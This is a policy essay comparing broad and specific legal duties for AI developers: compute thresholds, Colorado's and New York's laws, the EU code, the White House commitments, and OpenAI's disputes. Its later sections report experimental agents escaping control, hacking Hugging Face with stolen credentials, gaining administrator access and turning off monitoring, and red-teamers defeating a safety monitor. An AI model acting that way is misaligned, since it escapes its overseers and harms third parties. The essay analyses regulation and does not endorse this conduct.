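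When Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, he criticised its numerical threshold more than the duty it imposed. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of nine frontier AI frameworks, quotes his warning that smaller models "may emerge as equally or even more dangerous". A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same 10^26 threshold.

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 had no compute threshold and instead covered "high-risk" systems, meaning those that were a substantial factor in decisions about jobs, loans, housing and similar matters. It required the developers and users of these systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. A company could show that care by running a risk management programme consistent with the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), according to Mondaq's *Colorado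 Enacts Law Repealing And Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act*.

Colorado replaced the act with SB 26-189 on May 14, 2026, weeks before the act was due to take effect. The new law drops the duty of reasonable care and applies from January 1, 2027. From then, companies must give notice before an automated system materially influences an important decision. If the result is bad for the consumer, they must explain it within 30 days and offer "meaningful human review" where commercially reasonable. National Law Review's *Colorado’s SB 26-189* (2026) gives the penalty as up to $20,000 per violation.

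Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026) says some of the new duties may be harder to carry out than the old ones because they apply to each decision. A firm can adopt one risk programme for the whole company, but it must send a notice or an explanation to every affected person. Interim rules from October would add detail on what makes a human review meaningful, including how companies must train reviewers. A federal court has barred the Attorney General from starting enforcement for a period both sides agreed to, so the duties may apply for some time before anyone can punish a breach.

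### The EU's presumption and its Code of Practice

Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model that took more than 10^25 operations to train is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" and so to pose systemic risk. The provider can argue that its model is an exception. The European Commission can also designate a model itself, on its own initiative or after a warning from a scientific panel, according to its *Article 51* page. A developer that stays just under 10^25 in the EU is therefore less sure of avoiding regulation than one that stays just under 10^26 in California.

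Providers of systemic-risk models have broad duties to evaluate the models, assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents "without undue delay", and ensure an "adequate" level of cybersecurity. The detail comes from the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, a voluntary document that independent experts drafted with input from companies and civil society groups. According to CSIS, the code sets reporting deadlines based on the severity of the incident. Companies that sign it have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

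The code also requires outside evaluation, unless a similar model has already proved safe enough or the provider cannot find qualified evaluators. A provider that does not sign must show the Commission that it meets the law by other adequate means. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories, and Meta as a non-signatory. Meta has the same legal duties as the signatories but less certainty about what will satisfy them.

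The duties on general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the Commission gained power to enforce them on August 2, 2026. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments, delayed the rules for high-risk systems until December 2027, and until August 2028 for those inside regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

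| Law | Status in December 2026 | Who | Safety duty | Incident reports | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | In force since January 2026 | Over 10^26 operations; over $500 million revenue for most duties | Write and follow own framework | 15 days, or 24 hours | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act, New York | Starts January 2027 | As in California | Write and follow own framework | 72 hours, or 24 hours | $1 million, then $3 million |
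| SB 1047, California | Vetoed in 2024 | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million | Reasonable care | 72 hours | 10% of computing cost, then 30% |
| Colorado's 2024 act | Repealed before it started | Developers and users of high-risk systems | Reasonable care against discrimination | 90 days, for discrimination | $20,000 per violation |
| EU AI Act | Enforceable for general-purpose models since August 2026 | Over 10^25 operations, or designated | Assess and mitigate systemic risk | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days in the code | 3% of turnover or €15 million |

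### Counting to 10^26

The number of operations used to train a model has to be estimated, and one way is to start from the hardware. A leading AI chip of 2023 could perform about 10^15 operations a second at best, and a large training run might achieve 40% of that. At that rate, 29,000 chips running for 100 days perform almost exactly 10^26 operations, which is the threshold in SB 53. If the true rate were 35%, the total would be 0.88 × 10^26 and the model would fall outside the law. An outsider who knew exactly how many chips the company used, and for how long, still couldn't tell whether SB 53 applied.

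The other way is to calculate the total from the model's size and the amount of text it processes. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each word fragment, so a model with a trillion weights that processes 17 trillion fragments again needs about 10^26 operations. This method is more exact if the model uses all its weights on every fragment, but developers usually keep the weight and fragment counts secret.

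The laws also have to define which operations count toward their thresholds. SB 53 includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material modification by the developer. The EU law's preamble also includes computing used to generate artificial training data. Neither SB 53's definition nor the preamble mentions the many smaller experiments before a big training run, even though these experiments can be a large part of a model's cost.

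Because developers can keep their training compute secret, outsiders may be unable to tell which companies a precise numerical threshold covers. In May 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated that only three models exceeded 10^26 operations, two from xAI and one from OpenAI. CSIS relied on these estimates to conclude that SB 53 would in practice cover only those two companies. Six months later, Chip Dispatch reported that Anthropic was among the companies that must register under New York's identical threshold. Both may have been reasonable readings of the public evidence at the time.

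### Getting under the line

Better training methods reduce the computing that a given ability requires. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that the computing needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. Biden's order introduced the 10^26 figure in October 2023, 38 months ago. At one halving every eight months, the computing needed would have fallen 27-fold since then, so performance that took 10^26 operations in October 2023 would now take about 4 × 10^24.

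| Computing needed halves every | Operations needed by December 2026 | Time until it fell below the EU's 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 5 × 10^23 | 17 months |
| 8 months | 4 × 10^24 | 27 months |
| 14 months | 1.5 × 10^25 | 47 months |

On the middle estimate, a model as capable as the ones that worried Biden's officials would now fall below both the California and the EU thresholds. Progress since 2023 has probably been faster than the estimate, which would put such a model even further below them. But the estimate is for general performance at predicting text, and the computing needed for a specific dangerous ability could fall faster or slower.

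The largest developers stay above the threshold because they use the savings to train bigger models. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* cites projections of about 30 models above 10^26 operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The threshold should rise if the law aims to monitor whoever is at the frontier, but fall if it aims to cover every model that could help someone build a weapon.

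By January 1, 2027, and every year after, SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend whether to update the law's definitions so that they apply to models "at the frontier". The department must consider whether companies can tell in advance that the law covers them, how simple the test for coverage is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. The first two considerations are close to what Diver calls transparency and accessibility.

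A model can also fall below the threshold through distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the answers of a large one. Suppose a company spends 2 × 10^26 operations on a large model and 5 × 10^24 on a small one that imitates it. The small model may keep much of the large one's ability, but on its face SB 53 counts only the 5 × 10^24. The company remains a frontier developer, but its framework and incident reports need only cover its frontier models. New York tried to cover distilled models by name and then dropped the clause. CSIS thought that naming one technique might have missed later ones.

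*Beyond Training* (2026) cites Pistillo and Villalobos, who described four ways to reach frontier abilities below a training threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, and using more computing power when the model answers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that fine-tuning typically uses less than 1% of the computing power of the original training run. It also quotes the AI researcher Sara Hooker, who called hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

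Computing at the time of use is probably the hardest of these to regulate. A model can often solve harder problems if it works through many steps or produces many answers and picks the best. According to *Beyond Training*, none of the existing threshold regimes attaches a duty to this computing. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) suggests a weighted sum of the logarithms of training and usage computing. If usage had half the weight of training, a model trained with 10^25 operations would score the same as one trained with 10^26 if it used 100 times as much computing per answer. But customers choose how much computing to use after release, sometimes on their own machines, so a company could not know in advance whether a law based on the combined score covered its model.

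A developer can also keep a training run just below a threshold of 10^26 operations. A model's performance rises slowly with computing, so a company that planned a run of 1.05 × 10^26 operations could cut it to 0.98 × 10^26 and lose almost no performance. The leading companies have little reason to do this because they want the largest models they can afford, but companies slightly behind them have more reason to.

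The EU faces a similar problem with companies that modify other people's models. European Commission guidelines presume that a company becomes a provider if its modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original model, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission acknowledges that few modifications reach a third and that the company may not know the original figure. Fine-tuning usually takes less than 1%, so most of the modifications that matter will fall far below the threshold.

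### How a court would judge reasonable care

AI developers must take reasonable care even where no AI statute mentions it, because ordinary negligence law lets people sue a company whose carelessness injures them. SB 53 provides that its duties add to those under other laws, so a developer that fully complies with it can still lose a negligence case.

American courts sometimes use a formula from a 1947 case about a runaway barge. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a barge owner should take a precaution if it costs less than the probability of the accident multiplied by the loss. Suppose monitoring users for signs of cyberattacks would cost a developer $20 million a year, and a successful attack would do $1 billion of damage. One expert testifies that monitoring would lower the yearly chance of an attack by five percentage points, which is worth $50 million, so a careful company would have done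 it. Another credible expert puts the reduction at half a point, which is worth only $5 million, less than the monitoring costs. Courts had long experience of barges breaking loose, but they have no comparable record of AI catastrophes to help them choose between the experts.

Judges and juries often look at what similar companies do instead of doing the arithmetic. Custom is strong evidence but not conclusive. In a 1932 case, *The T.J. Hooper*, two tugs lost their barges in a storm they would have avoided with working radios. The appeals court held the owner liable even though few tug owners supplied radios then. An AI developer could therefore be held liable even if all its rivals were equally careless.

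Because there are so few frontier developers, courts have only a little industry custom to consult. If four of five developers test whether new models can help people make biological weapons, the fifth will have trouble explaining why it doesn't. But if all five test and each stops at a different point, a court can't determine from their practice how much testing is enough. SB 1047 would have directed courts to make this kind of comparison. The factors it listed included the quality of a developer's safety protocol, how faithfully the developer followed it, and how its quality compared with that of protocols from developers of comparable models. The bill didn't say how to weigh these factors, which is the fault Diver found in lists of factors generally.

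The precise duties in SB 53 would help a court decide a negligence claim. Because large developers must publish their frameworks and summaries of their risk assessments, a claimant's lawyer can compare them without obtaining internal records. If a developer broke a published promise, the claimant could use the document as evidence. In California, breaking a safety statute can also create a presumption of negligence, but only if the breach caused the injury and the statute was meant to prevent that kind of injury. Abandoning a safeguard might meet that test, but filing an incident report late rarely would.

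### Standards and safe harbours

Technical standards can supply some of the detail that broad duties leave out. The best known, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, mostly describe processes such as assigning responsibility, identifying risks and keeping records. A company that follows them can show that it considered risks systematically, but they don't give a court a way to decide whether it should have released a particular model.

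A safe harbour goes further by giving legal protection to companies that follow a named standard. Colorado's 2024 act included one, which let a company defend itself against the Attorney General if it followed a recognised framework such as NIST's and had found and fixed its violation through testing, user feedback or internal review. The replacement law has no such defence. Jones Walker advises companies to keep the programmes they built to qualify for it, as sound governance. According to Mondaq's account of the repeal, businesses will probably still use such frameworks to show reasonable care. An early draft of California's SB 813 would also have helped developers with certified models defend themselves in injury lawsuits.

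Safe harbours make a broad duty cheaper to follow, particularly for small firms that can't pay for much advice. But whoever writes the standard decides what counts as care, and companies have little reason to do more than it requires. British banks would probably have won their court case over compensation if following the detailed sales rules for payment protection insurance had given them a safe harbour. Colorado's requirement that a company also find and fix its own violations was a sensible guard against this, since a firm could not qualify on paperwork alone.

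The EU's code offers weaker protection than a true safe harbour. Signing gives a company a recognised way to show compliance, but the Commission can still investigate it. That seems the better design while nobody knows which safeguards work, though it leaves signatories less sure of their legal position.

### The case for each design

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that compute thresholds target regulation well because only a few companies can do frontier training runs, and each does only one or two a year. A university laboratory can tell immediately that such a law doesn't apply to it. Under a general duty of reasonable care, the same laboratory might consult a lawyer or give up a harmless project.

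John Bailey, in AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. On this view, SB 53 deliberately leaves the safety content to companies, since a list of safeguards required in 2025 would already look dated.

Defenders of reasonable care can reply that their duty doesn't need updating, because what counts as careful changes as companies learn more. The duty also covers small distilled models as well as giant ones, so a company can't avoid it by staying just under a size limit. But a company can exploit the duty's vagueness by choosing the most convenient of several defensible readings, as Feldman and Harel's experiments would lead one to expect where money is at stake. This encourages companies to change how they describe their models, instead of changing the models themselves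 to stay under a threshold.

Critics of SB 1047 argued that, with no way to add other measures, the bill could end up covering routine development as its thresholds aged while missing smaller, efficient models that are worrying, according to a Carnegie Endowment (2025) paper on state bills. SB 53 has the same weakness, but the consequences are less serious. If SB 53 misses a dangerous model, the public loses a framework and a report, whereas under SB 1047 it would have lost the statute's main protection.

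Duties defined by numbers and dates cost less to enforce than broad ones. The state needs internal records to prove that a company ignored its framework, and it needs both internal records and expert witnesses to prove a lack of reasonable care. Under SB 53's $1 million cap, a hard case against a rich developer could cost the state more than it might win. New York can impose higher penalties for repeated violations, and a European fine of 3% of turnover would cover the cost of a long investigation.

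Another Carnegie Endowment (2025) paper proposes avoiding the compute problem by regulating large AI developers as companies, much as American law regulates banks and insurers, whose risky products also change quickly. The rules would then cover all of a developer's models, including the small ones. SB 53 partly does this with its revenue threshold, but that threshold applies only to companies that train a model using more than 10^26 operations. A rich company that never trains one is not covered, however capable its models become.

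How quickly a threshold goes out of date depends on who can change it. Changing California's takes a new statute, because the Department of Technology can only recommend changes. The European Commission can raise or lower the EU's 10^25 threshold without new legislation. Bertuzzi (2026) reported that in April 2026 the Commission had not committed to doing so, although experts and EU governments had urged an update and tens of models were about to cross the threshold. Trump's voluntary scheme for frontier models sets no number and leaves the definition to the director of the National Security Agency. That definition can't go out of date in the same way, but developers can't work out beforehand whether it applies to their models.

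## What AI companies did under specific and broad duties

Few AI laws have been in force long enough for anyone to observe how companies respond, so the evidence comes from two surveys and a few disputes. The oldest of these laws applies to companies that use AI to choose staff. It imposes a very specific duty but loosely defines who must perform it.

### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, applies to employers that use certain software to screen candidates for jobs or promotion. These employers must have an independent auditor test the software for bias each year, publish a summary of the results, and tell candidates that they use the software.

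Local Law 144 specifies exactly what the auditor must calculate. The auditor finds the share of each sex and racial group that the software selects, then divides it by the share for the group with the highest selection rate. If the software advances 60 of 200 men (30%) and 45 of 180 women (25%), the "impact ratio" for women is 25 ÷ 30, or 0.83. US employment officials have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a reason to look for discrimination. The law sets no minimum, so an employer only has to measure and publish the ratios.

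The definition of who is covered is much looser. The software must "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under the city's rules, it does so if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a human judgement. The law therefore applies to an employer that gives the software's score 40% of the weight, an interview 35% and the candidate's CV 25%, but not if the employer keeps the same software and swaps the first two weights. Outsiders can't see the weights, and many managers have probably never set any.

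For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 Cornell University students searched for employers' audit reports and notices as a job seeker would. In October and November 2023, they checked 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The researchers confirmed 18 audit reports and 13 notices, and only 11 employers had published both. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had published an audit report.

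The researchers did not conclude that the other 95% were breaking the law. An employer with nothing on its website might not use such software, or might use it in a way the definition doesn't cover. It might send its notices by email, which the law allows, or have posted the documents where the students didn't find them. It might also be breaking the law because it had never heard of it, was still looking for an auditor, or preferred to keep its audit private. The researchers call this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can count the employers that comply but can't tell how many of the others were required to. The 14 audits would mean that about half complied if a tenth of the 267 employers used covered software, but only about a tenth complied if half of them used it.

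The consumer group Consumer Reports then emailed employers to ask whether the students had missed anything. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them, a claim that the definition made easy to make and hard to check. Another employer said it used such software elsewhere but had chosen not to use it for New York jobs, to comply with the law. The law seems to have changed what that company did, but a count of published audits would not show this.

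The published results look suspiciously good. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the reports were below 0.8. In a companion study, people who work for audit firms said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that line, and several said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. The city can fine employers $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, which the researchers put at a theoretical maximum of $547,500 a year. But a published ratio of 0.7 could become evidence in a discrimination lawsuit that costs far more, so the employers with the worst results had the most to lose by complying, even though the duty was very precise.

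The students searched only four months after the law took effect, but enforcement was still weak two years later. New York State's comptroller audited how the responsible city department enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the results. The department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. Several of the 17 could concern the same company, so they don't give a rate of non-compliance. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. It also relied on complaints, although 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department.

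The law's exact requirements probably helped the second team, which could compare each document with a fixed list. But the list had little effect while the department was not using it. The department accepted most of the comptroller's recommendations. One recommendation is to interview employers and have them demonstrate their software where appropriate. This could give the city its first real way to test a claim that the law does not apply.

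### Promises to the White House

In 2023, 15 AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on safety, security and public trust, and Apple made them in 2024. There was no penalty for breaking the commitments, and nobody was responsible for monitoring whether companies kept them. They are still useful evidence because the companies made the same mixture of concrete and open-ended promises at about the same time.

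*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) split the commitments into 30 items and judged whether each company had met each one, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI met 25 items and Apple met four.

The table sorts some of the items by how easily an outsider could check them.

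| Promise | How an outsider could check | Companies credited, of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Report what the model can do | Read the report | 16 |
| Join a forum for sharing information | Read the membership list | 16 |
| Report uses for which the model is unsuitable | Read the report | 15 |
| Share information with other companies | Only if companies disclose it | 9 |
| Test for every risk named in the commitment | Only if companies disclose it | 2 |
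| Share information with the government | Only if companies disclose it | 2 |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | Only if companies disclose it | 1 |
| Empower trust and safety teams | Unclear what would count | 2 |
| Help citizens understand the technology | Unclear what would count | 0 |

Companies did very well on concrete promises that are by nature kept in public, but about as badly on concrete promises about internal conduct as on open-ended ones. Concrete wording alone doesn't explain the difference. A company that sells access to a model wants customers to know what it can do, and every company got credit for joining a forum because all 16 belonged to the same government-run consortium. An insider threat programme costs money, and a company may have good reason not to describe it.

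The low scores for internal conduct may therefore reflect secrecy more than neglect. Only one of the eight commitments was about reporting to the public, so a company could keep its word on the others and publish nothing. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights, some of which hardly develop models at all. (The paper gives the average for this commitment as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. The lower figure must be the right one, because only five companies scored anything and none got more than two of the three points, which limits the average to 21%.)

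Vague wording also made the scoring less reliable. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and item and agreed on 76% of them. They describe this agreement as substantial, though two people guessing at the same overall rates would agree about half the time. The researchers blamed much of the disagreement on the ambiguity of the commitments. For the vaguest items, they gave credit for any constructive step that met a minimum standard. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child protection groups, although encryption makes some abuse on its platforms impossible to detect. A stricter scorer could have denied Meta the point on the same facts.

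Companies can also score high on a promise that does not apply to them. They averaged 92% on labelling AI-generated sound and images, but half of them make no models that produce either and passed automatically. The eight that do make such models averaged 84%, still the best result for any commitment. Most of those eight help run the industry body that writes a labelling standard, so they already had a specification to follow.

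The researchers recommend precise commitments that name a goal and the evidence that would prove it was met. Their study supports this mainly as a way to find out what companies did. It has no measurements from before 2023, so it can't show whether any wording changed a company's behaviour. Although all sixteen companies had signed much the same text, the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading developers, averaged 74%, and the other ten averaged 41%.

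### GPT-5.3-Codex and a company's own rule

SB 53 makes some promises of this kind binding, since large developers must follow the frameworks they publish. The first public dispute over this duty arose within six weeks of the law taking effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first to reach "high" cybersecurity risk under the company's Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project said the release lacked safeguards against deception and sabotage.

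According to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, OpenAI said the safeguards were necessary only if high cyber risk came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. It also called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report it released with the model.

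According to that report, a model with a tendency to copy itself out of the company or sabotage its research might lack the hacking skill to succeed. High cyber ability removes this obstacle, but the model would also have to work without help for a long time. OpenAI said it had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had either the tendency or the autonomy. It also said it had no robust test or threshold for long-range autonomy and was relying on proxies, such as a benchmark of command-line tasks.

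The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, so the company couldn't prove that the new one fell short on autonomy. It added that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the text did not look ambiguous to him. An earlier commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, described cybersecurity as the only risk category that triggers safeguards against misalignment. This fits the Midas Project's reading, but it doesn't settle whether cyber ability without autonomy was enough to trigger the safeguards.

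Judging by its own report, OpenAI had probably not fulfilled the duty if the safeguards were required. For five months it had been monitoring how its staff used its models, but not in real time. OpenAI said that it did not protect against harm in the way a formal safeguards report on internal use would demand. The dispute was therefore about whether the duty applied, as it was for New York employers who said that their software fell outside the law. In both cases the company itself judged whether it was covered, using facts that outsiders couldn't check. Even OpenAI lacked a reliable way to measure the fact that decided whether the duty applied to it.

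OpenAI did much more about misuse by customers, where it agreed that the framework applied. There, safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and the company's own Safety Advisory Group decides whether they do. Expert testers spent 3,526 hours attacking one part of the system, a monitor that blocks harmful answers, and found six methods that defeated it on every sample request. OpenAI decided that these were no reason to delay the release and said it would fix them. The UK's AI Security Institute found another method in about ten hours. OpenAI may well have been right to go ahead, given its other layers of protection, but because the rule sets no numerical threshold, nobody outside the company could have proved a breach.

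OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is mainly concerned with "severe harm," which it defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. SB 53's threshold for catastrophic risk is much lower, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. OpenAI says its safeguards also address many smaller harms, but a company that writes its own rule can focus it on different harms than the law does.

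OpenAI could have easily avoided the dispute by writing the autonomy condition into its framework before the release, since SB 53 lets developers revise their frameworks. When Nolan asked about enforcement, the Attorney General's office said it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

The Midas Project made new allegations in September, and this alleged breach was easier to check. In *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, Forlini (2026) reported that OpenAI had published a second document in May, the Frontier Governance Framework, to meet the law's requirements. In the framework, OpenAI says it will assess each new model for four kinds of risk (cyber offense, weapons such as biological ones, harmful manipulation, and loss of control) and assign a tier from one to three for each. The Midas Project found no tiers in the safety reports for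 three releases since May, including GPT-6 Astra.

OpenAI again said it was confident it had complied. It had assessed the models under the older Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach, and had rated Astra "critical" for cyber risk, the highest level. But that framework has no category for loss of control, which the Hugging Face hack in July had made the most prominent of the four risks.

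Anyone can check whether a safety report gives a tier, whereas the February allegation depended on how to read an unclear condition. Some doubt remains, because OpenAI could have assigned tiers internally without publishing them, and failing to assign them might breach a different part of the law from failing to publish them. Even so, more exact promises made the company's record look worse, though it may have followed its rules just as closely in September as in February. The same measurement problem made specific duties look less effective in the audits of federal agencies.

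### The Hugging Face hack

California's case against OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack rests on broader law. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* gives the state's version of the facts, which OpenAI has not yet had to answer in court. OpenAI builds safeguards into the models it releases but omits or removes them for some experiments. The July attack involved hundreds of agents running on experimental models and lasted about two and a half days. OpenAI has said that it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), the agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw.

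The state alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs of escaped agents for weeks before the attack. It also says that OpenAI told the Attorney General's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK notes that these are self-reported losses of control, not confirmed cyberattacks. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI's models reached non-public data on Australian government websites in June and that agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI.

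OpenAI conceded in its February safety report that monitoring after the fact could not prevent harm. In early October, it reported that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and turn monitoring off, which Bonta's complaint also cites. Neither fact proves that the safeguards disputed in February would have stopped the July attack, which came from different models in a test environment. But those safeguards were meant to address this kind of risk, so the scope of that unclear sentence mattered a great deal.

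### What California asks the court to do

The complaint, filed on November 16, 2026, opens with two laws much older than modern AI. The Unfair Competition Law covers "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices, and public nuisance law covers conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people. On the nuisance claim, the state argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value, which resembles the cost-benefit analysis in a negligence case.

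The state says that OpenAI assured the public that its tests took place under strict control and constant oversight, and that it "failed to comply with its own internal policies". The second allegation resembles the Midas Project's claim about SB 53. But under the Unfair Competition Law, the state can argue that OpenAI's assurances misled people even if no AI statute required them. US regulators have long used similar laws against companies that break their own privacy policies. A broad ban on deception can therefore make a company's specific promises enforceable, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less, much as New York employers had a reason not to publish bad audits.

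The $2,500 per violation that the state seeks would apply to each of two named defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. Whether the total would exceed SB 53's cap of $1 million per violation depends on what the court counts as a violation:

| If the court counted | Violations | Maximum penalty from both defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Each reported loss of control | 80 | $400,000 |
| Each agent in the Hugging Face attack | 700 | $3.5 million |
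| Each of 100,000 misled customers (an invented number) | 100,000 | $500 million |

California courts have sometimes counted one violation for each person a company misled, and judges can set penalties below the maximum. The precise sum in the statute is therefore a poor guide to what a defendant might pay. That unpredictability might make a company more careful than a small fixed fine would.

The state also wants the court to make OpenAI give up profits from the alleged misconduct and change its practices. An order to change practices could matter more than any fine. Telling OpenAI to "test models safely" would only repeat the broad duty, but banning any connection between certain test machines and the internet would create a specific duty for OpenAI alone. However, the Inter-American Court was less often clear when the task was hard, and a judge would need to understand AI testing well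 to write a clear and good order.

OpenAI objected that the lawsuit singles it out. It also told the Associated Press that since the hack it had published technical and independent reports and created a framework for identifying when agents depart from its instructions or goals. It had earlier called the hack a "warning shot" and promised stronger controls on agents, more isolated test environments and significantly more money for intervening when models misbehave, according to the Los Angeles Times. In August, it also urged California to strengthen SB 53 (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). No court has ruled on the state's claims.

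OpenAI told CBS News that it has engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office. But the state accuses the company of obstructing its investigations, Johnson (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*. The state says OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. A subpoena is a fairly specific duty, since it tells one company which documents to produce and by when. If the state is right, OpenAI did the minimum even under a specific duty. But the company did disclose the figure of more than 80 incidents, which the state then put in its complaint.

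The California lawsuit is reasonable evidence that broad duties let officials act on harm that the drafters of a precise law did not foresee, much as British regulators did over payment protection insurance. It is weaker evidence that broad duties prevent harm. Both laws applied to OpenAI throughout the months before the attack. If the state's allegations are true, the company still failed to secure its tests, perhaps because nobody had yet used the laws against an AI developer for this kind of conduct. A ruling against OpenAI would make it much clearer to other developers what the broad laws require of them.

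### Companies that challenged or declined the duty

Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, sued in federal court at the end of December 2025 to block enforcement of a California law on training data, days before the law took effect. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reports that the law requires companies with generative AI to disclose the contents of the datasets they train on. xAI argues that its datasets are trade secrets, valuable because they are not public, and that forcing it to reveal them is unconstitutional.

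A company can answer a broad duty with a general statement and then argue about whether it was enough. It has much less room to do that when a law lists what it must disclose, so a company that strongly objects may see a lawsuit as its best option. Counts of met deadlines don't measure this drawback of precise wording. Precision gives willing companies clear instructions, but it also gives opponents a clear target, as Mendelson argued about bills in Congress.

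But xAI also challenged Colorado's 2024 act, which imposes a broad duty of reasonable care. The company has sued over both an exact law and a broad one, so it seems to care more about how much a duty burdens it than about how the law is worded. A company can object that a broad law fails to tell it what is forbidden, or that a disclosure law forces it to speak or give up property. Neither lawsuit is much evidence of how xAI would behave under a law that had survived its challenge.

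The EU let companies meet the AI Act either by following the detailed measures in its Code of Practice or by finding their own way to comply. In July 2025, xAI signed the code's chapter on safety and security but not those on transparency and copyright, which is consistent with its objection in California to revealing training data. Meta refused to sign any of the code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went beyond the Act.

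Meta's complaint about uncertainty was surprising because the code was meant to reduce it. Meta may have found the code's terms unclear, or it may have preferred to stay free to argue later about what counts as adequate. If Meta wanted that freedom, it is an exception to Baker and Raskolnikov's expectation that large, well-advised companies prefer clear rules.

The Commission's power to fine providers of general-purpose models is only four months old. In time, the code could provide the closest thing in AI law to a fair comparison of broad and detailed wording, because Meta and the signatories have the same legal duties but only the signatories have accepted the detailed version. Researchers could compare how quickly each reports serious incidents and how often the Commission has to ask each for more information. They would need the Commission's help, because signatories send their safety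 frameworks and model reports mainly to its AI Office, not the public. They would also face the selection problem again, because companies already doing most of what the code requires had the least reason to refuse it.

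## How firms' resources and incentives shape implementation

Firms under the same duty often behave very differently. The leading AI developers scored far higher on their White House promises than other companies that had signed much the same text, so wording alone doesn't explain the difference. Researchers have mostly studied the other causes in older industries, by asking farmers, pulp mills, cafés and hairdressers what they know, what they can afford and whose disapproval they fear.

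### Fear, duty and knowing the rules

People may obey a pollution rule because they fear a fine, feel a duty to comply, or want others' approval. Winter and May (2001) tested all three motives among Danish farmers in *Motivation for Compliance with Environmental Regulations*. They found that duty and the wish for approval influenced compliance as much as calculations about punishment did.

Knowing the rules was also critical to compliance. Shimshack's (2007) review for EPA, *Monitoring, Enforcement, & Environmental Compliance*, reports that farmers who knew the rules well had compliance levels 28% higher than farmers who knew them poorly. If the second group followed 60 of every 100 rules, the first would follow about 77.

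Some of that gap may exist because farmers who care about complying take the trouble to learn the rules. Shimshack thinks knowledge itself matters, because a later study found that facilities with more complex hazardous waste rules broke them more often, and facilities don't choose how complex their rules are. The finding also fits Diver's prediction that detail eventually lowers compliance. Winter and May similarly found that inspectors' formality helped compliance only up to a point.

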